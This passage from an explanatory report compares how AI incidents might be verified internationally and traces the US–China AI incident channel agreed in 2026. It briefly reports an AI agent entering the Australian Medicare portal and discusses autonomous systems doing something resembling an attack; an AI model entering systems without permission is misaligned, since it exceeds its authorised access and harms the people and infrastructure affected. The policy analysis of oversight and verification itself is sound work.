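| Chemical weapons inspectorate | Any member of the convention | Members must accept a challenge inspection | Breaches of the convention and, in Syria, who was responsible |
| National AI institutes | The institute or its government | Public models and those that companies provide | How a model behaves in tests |
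| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Usually the company | What the company allows | What happened, within agreed limits |

AISI and CAISI could show that a Chinese model was capable of an attack, but that would not prove it had carried one out. Outside evaluators can get much closer to the evidence, but a company can withhold its worst incident from them, and a foreign military project would probably not invite them.

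The UN model would be easier to copy for AI because it needs no permanent staff. Governments could nominate specialists now and agree on how victims should preserve logs. After an incident, at least two laboratories could receive identical copies of the logs, along with ordinary logs as controls, without being told which country was suspected. That would be enough to examine a break-in if the victim's country cooperated. Inspectors would still need the accused state's consent to enter the AI laboratory the agent came from, unless a treaty already required access.

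### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed on a more modest system for notifying each other about AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng proposed before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, it could include warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. Either government could also tell the other when one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack.

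At the summit, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. The White House described the outcome similarly but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

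The public accounts omit the most important details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that an agent entering websites in either country without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

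The announced terms give neither side a way to verify what the other tells it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an AI agent in sensitive infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. If Beijing says an agent has malfunctioned, Washington will have to judge that statement from its own evidence or ask for logs that Beijing may not want to share.

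The channel could still prevent some false accusations. A government could ask its rival about an incident privately before going public. In 1980, by contrast, White House officials leaked the Sverdlovsk story before Moscow had replied. A prompt and detailed answer might correct a mistake like the one about the Chinese ship. Silence would be harder to interpret. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, even though both governments agreed that the balloon existed.

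Allied and neutral governments would learn little from a private channel unless one side published what had been shared through it. Publishing would make the channel less useful, since a government that expects its warnings to be used to accuse it will stop sending them. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

On 10 November Bessent said that the United States and China were establishing a direct line for prompt warnings of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent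 says* (2026) reports. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the Chinese summary also promised more cooperation on AI. So the leaders discussed AI in November as planned, but neither VOA's report nor Rediff's mentions a separate session of the new dialogue or an operating incident channel.
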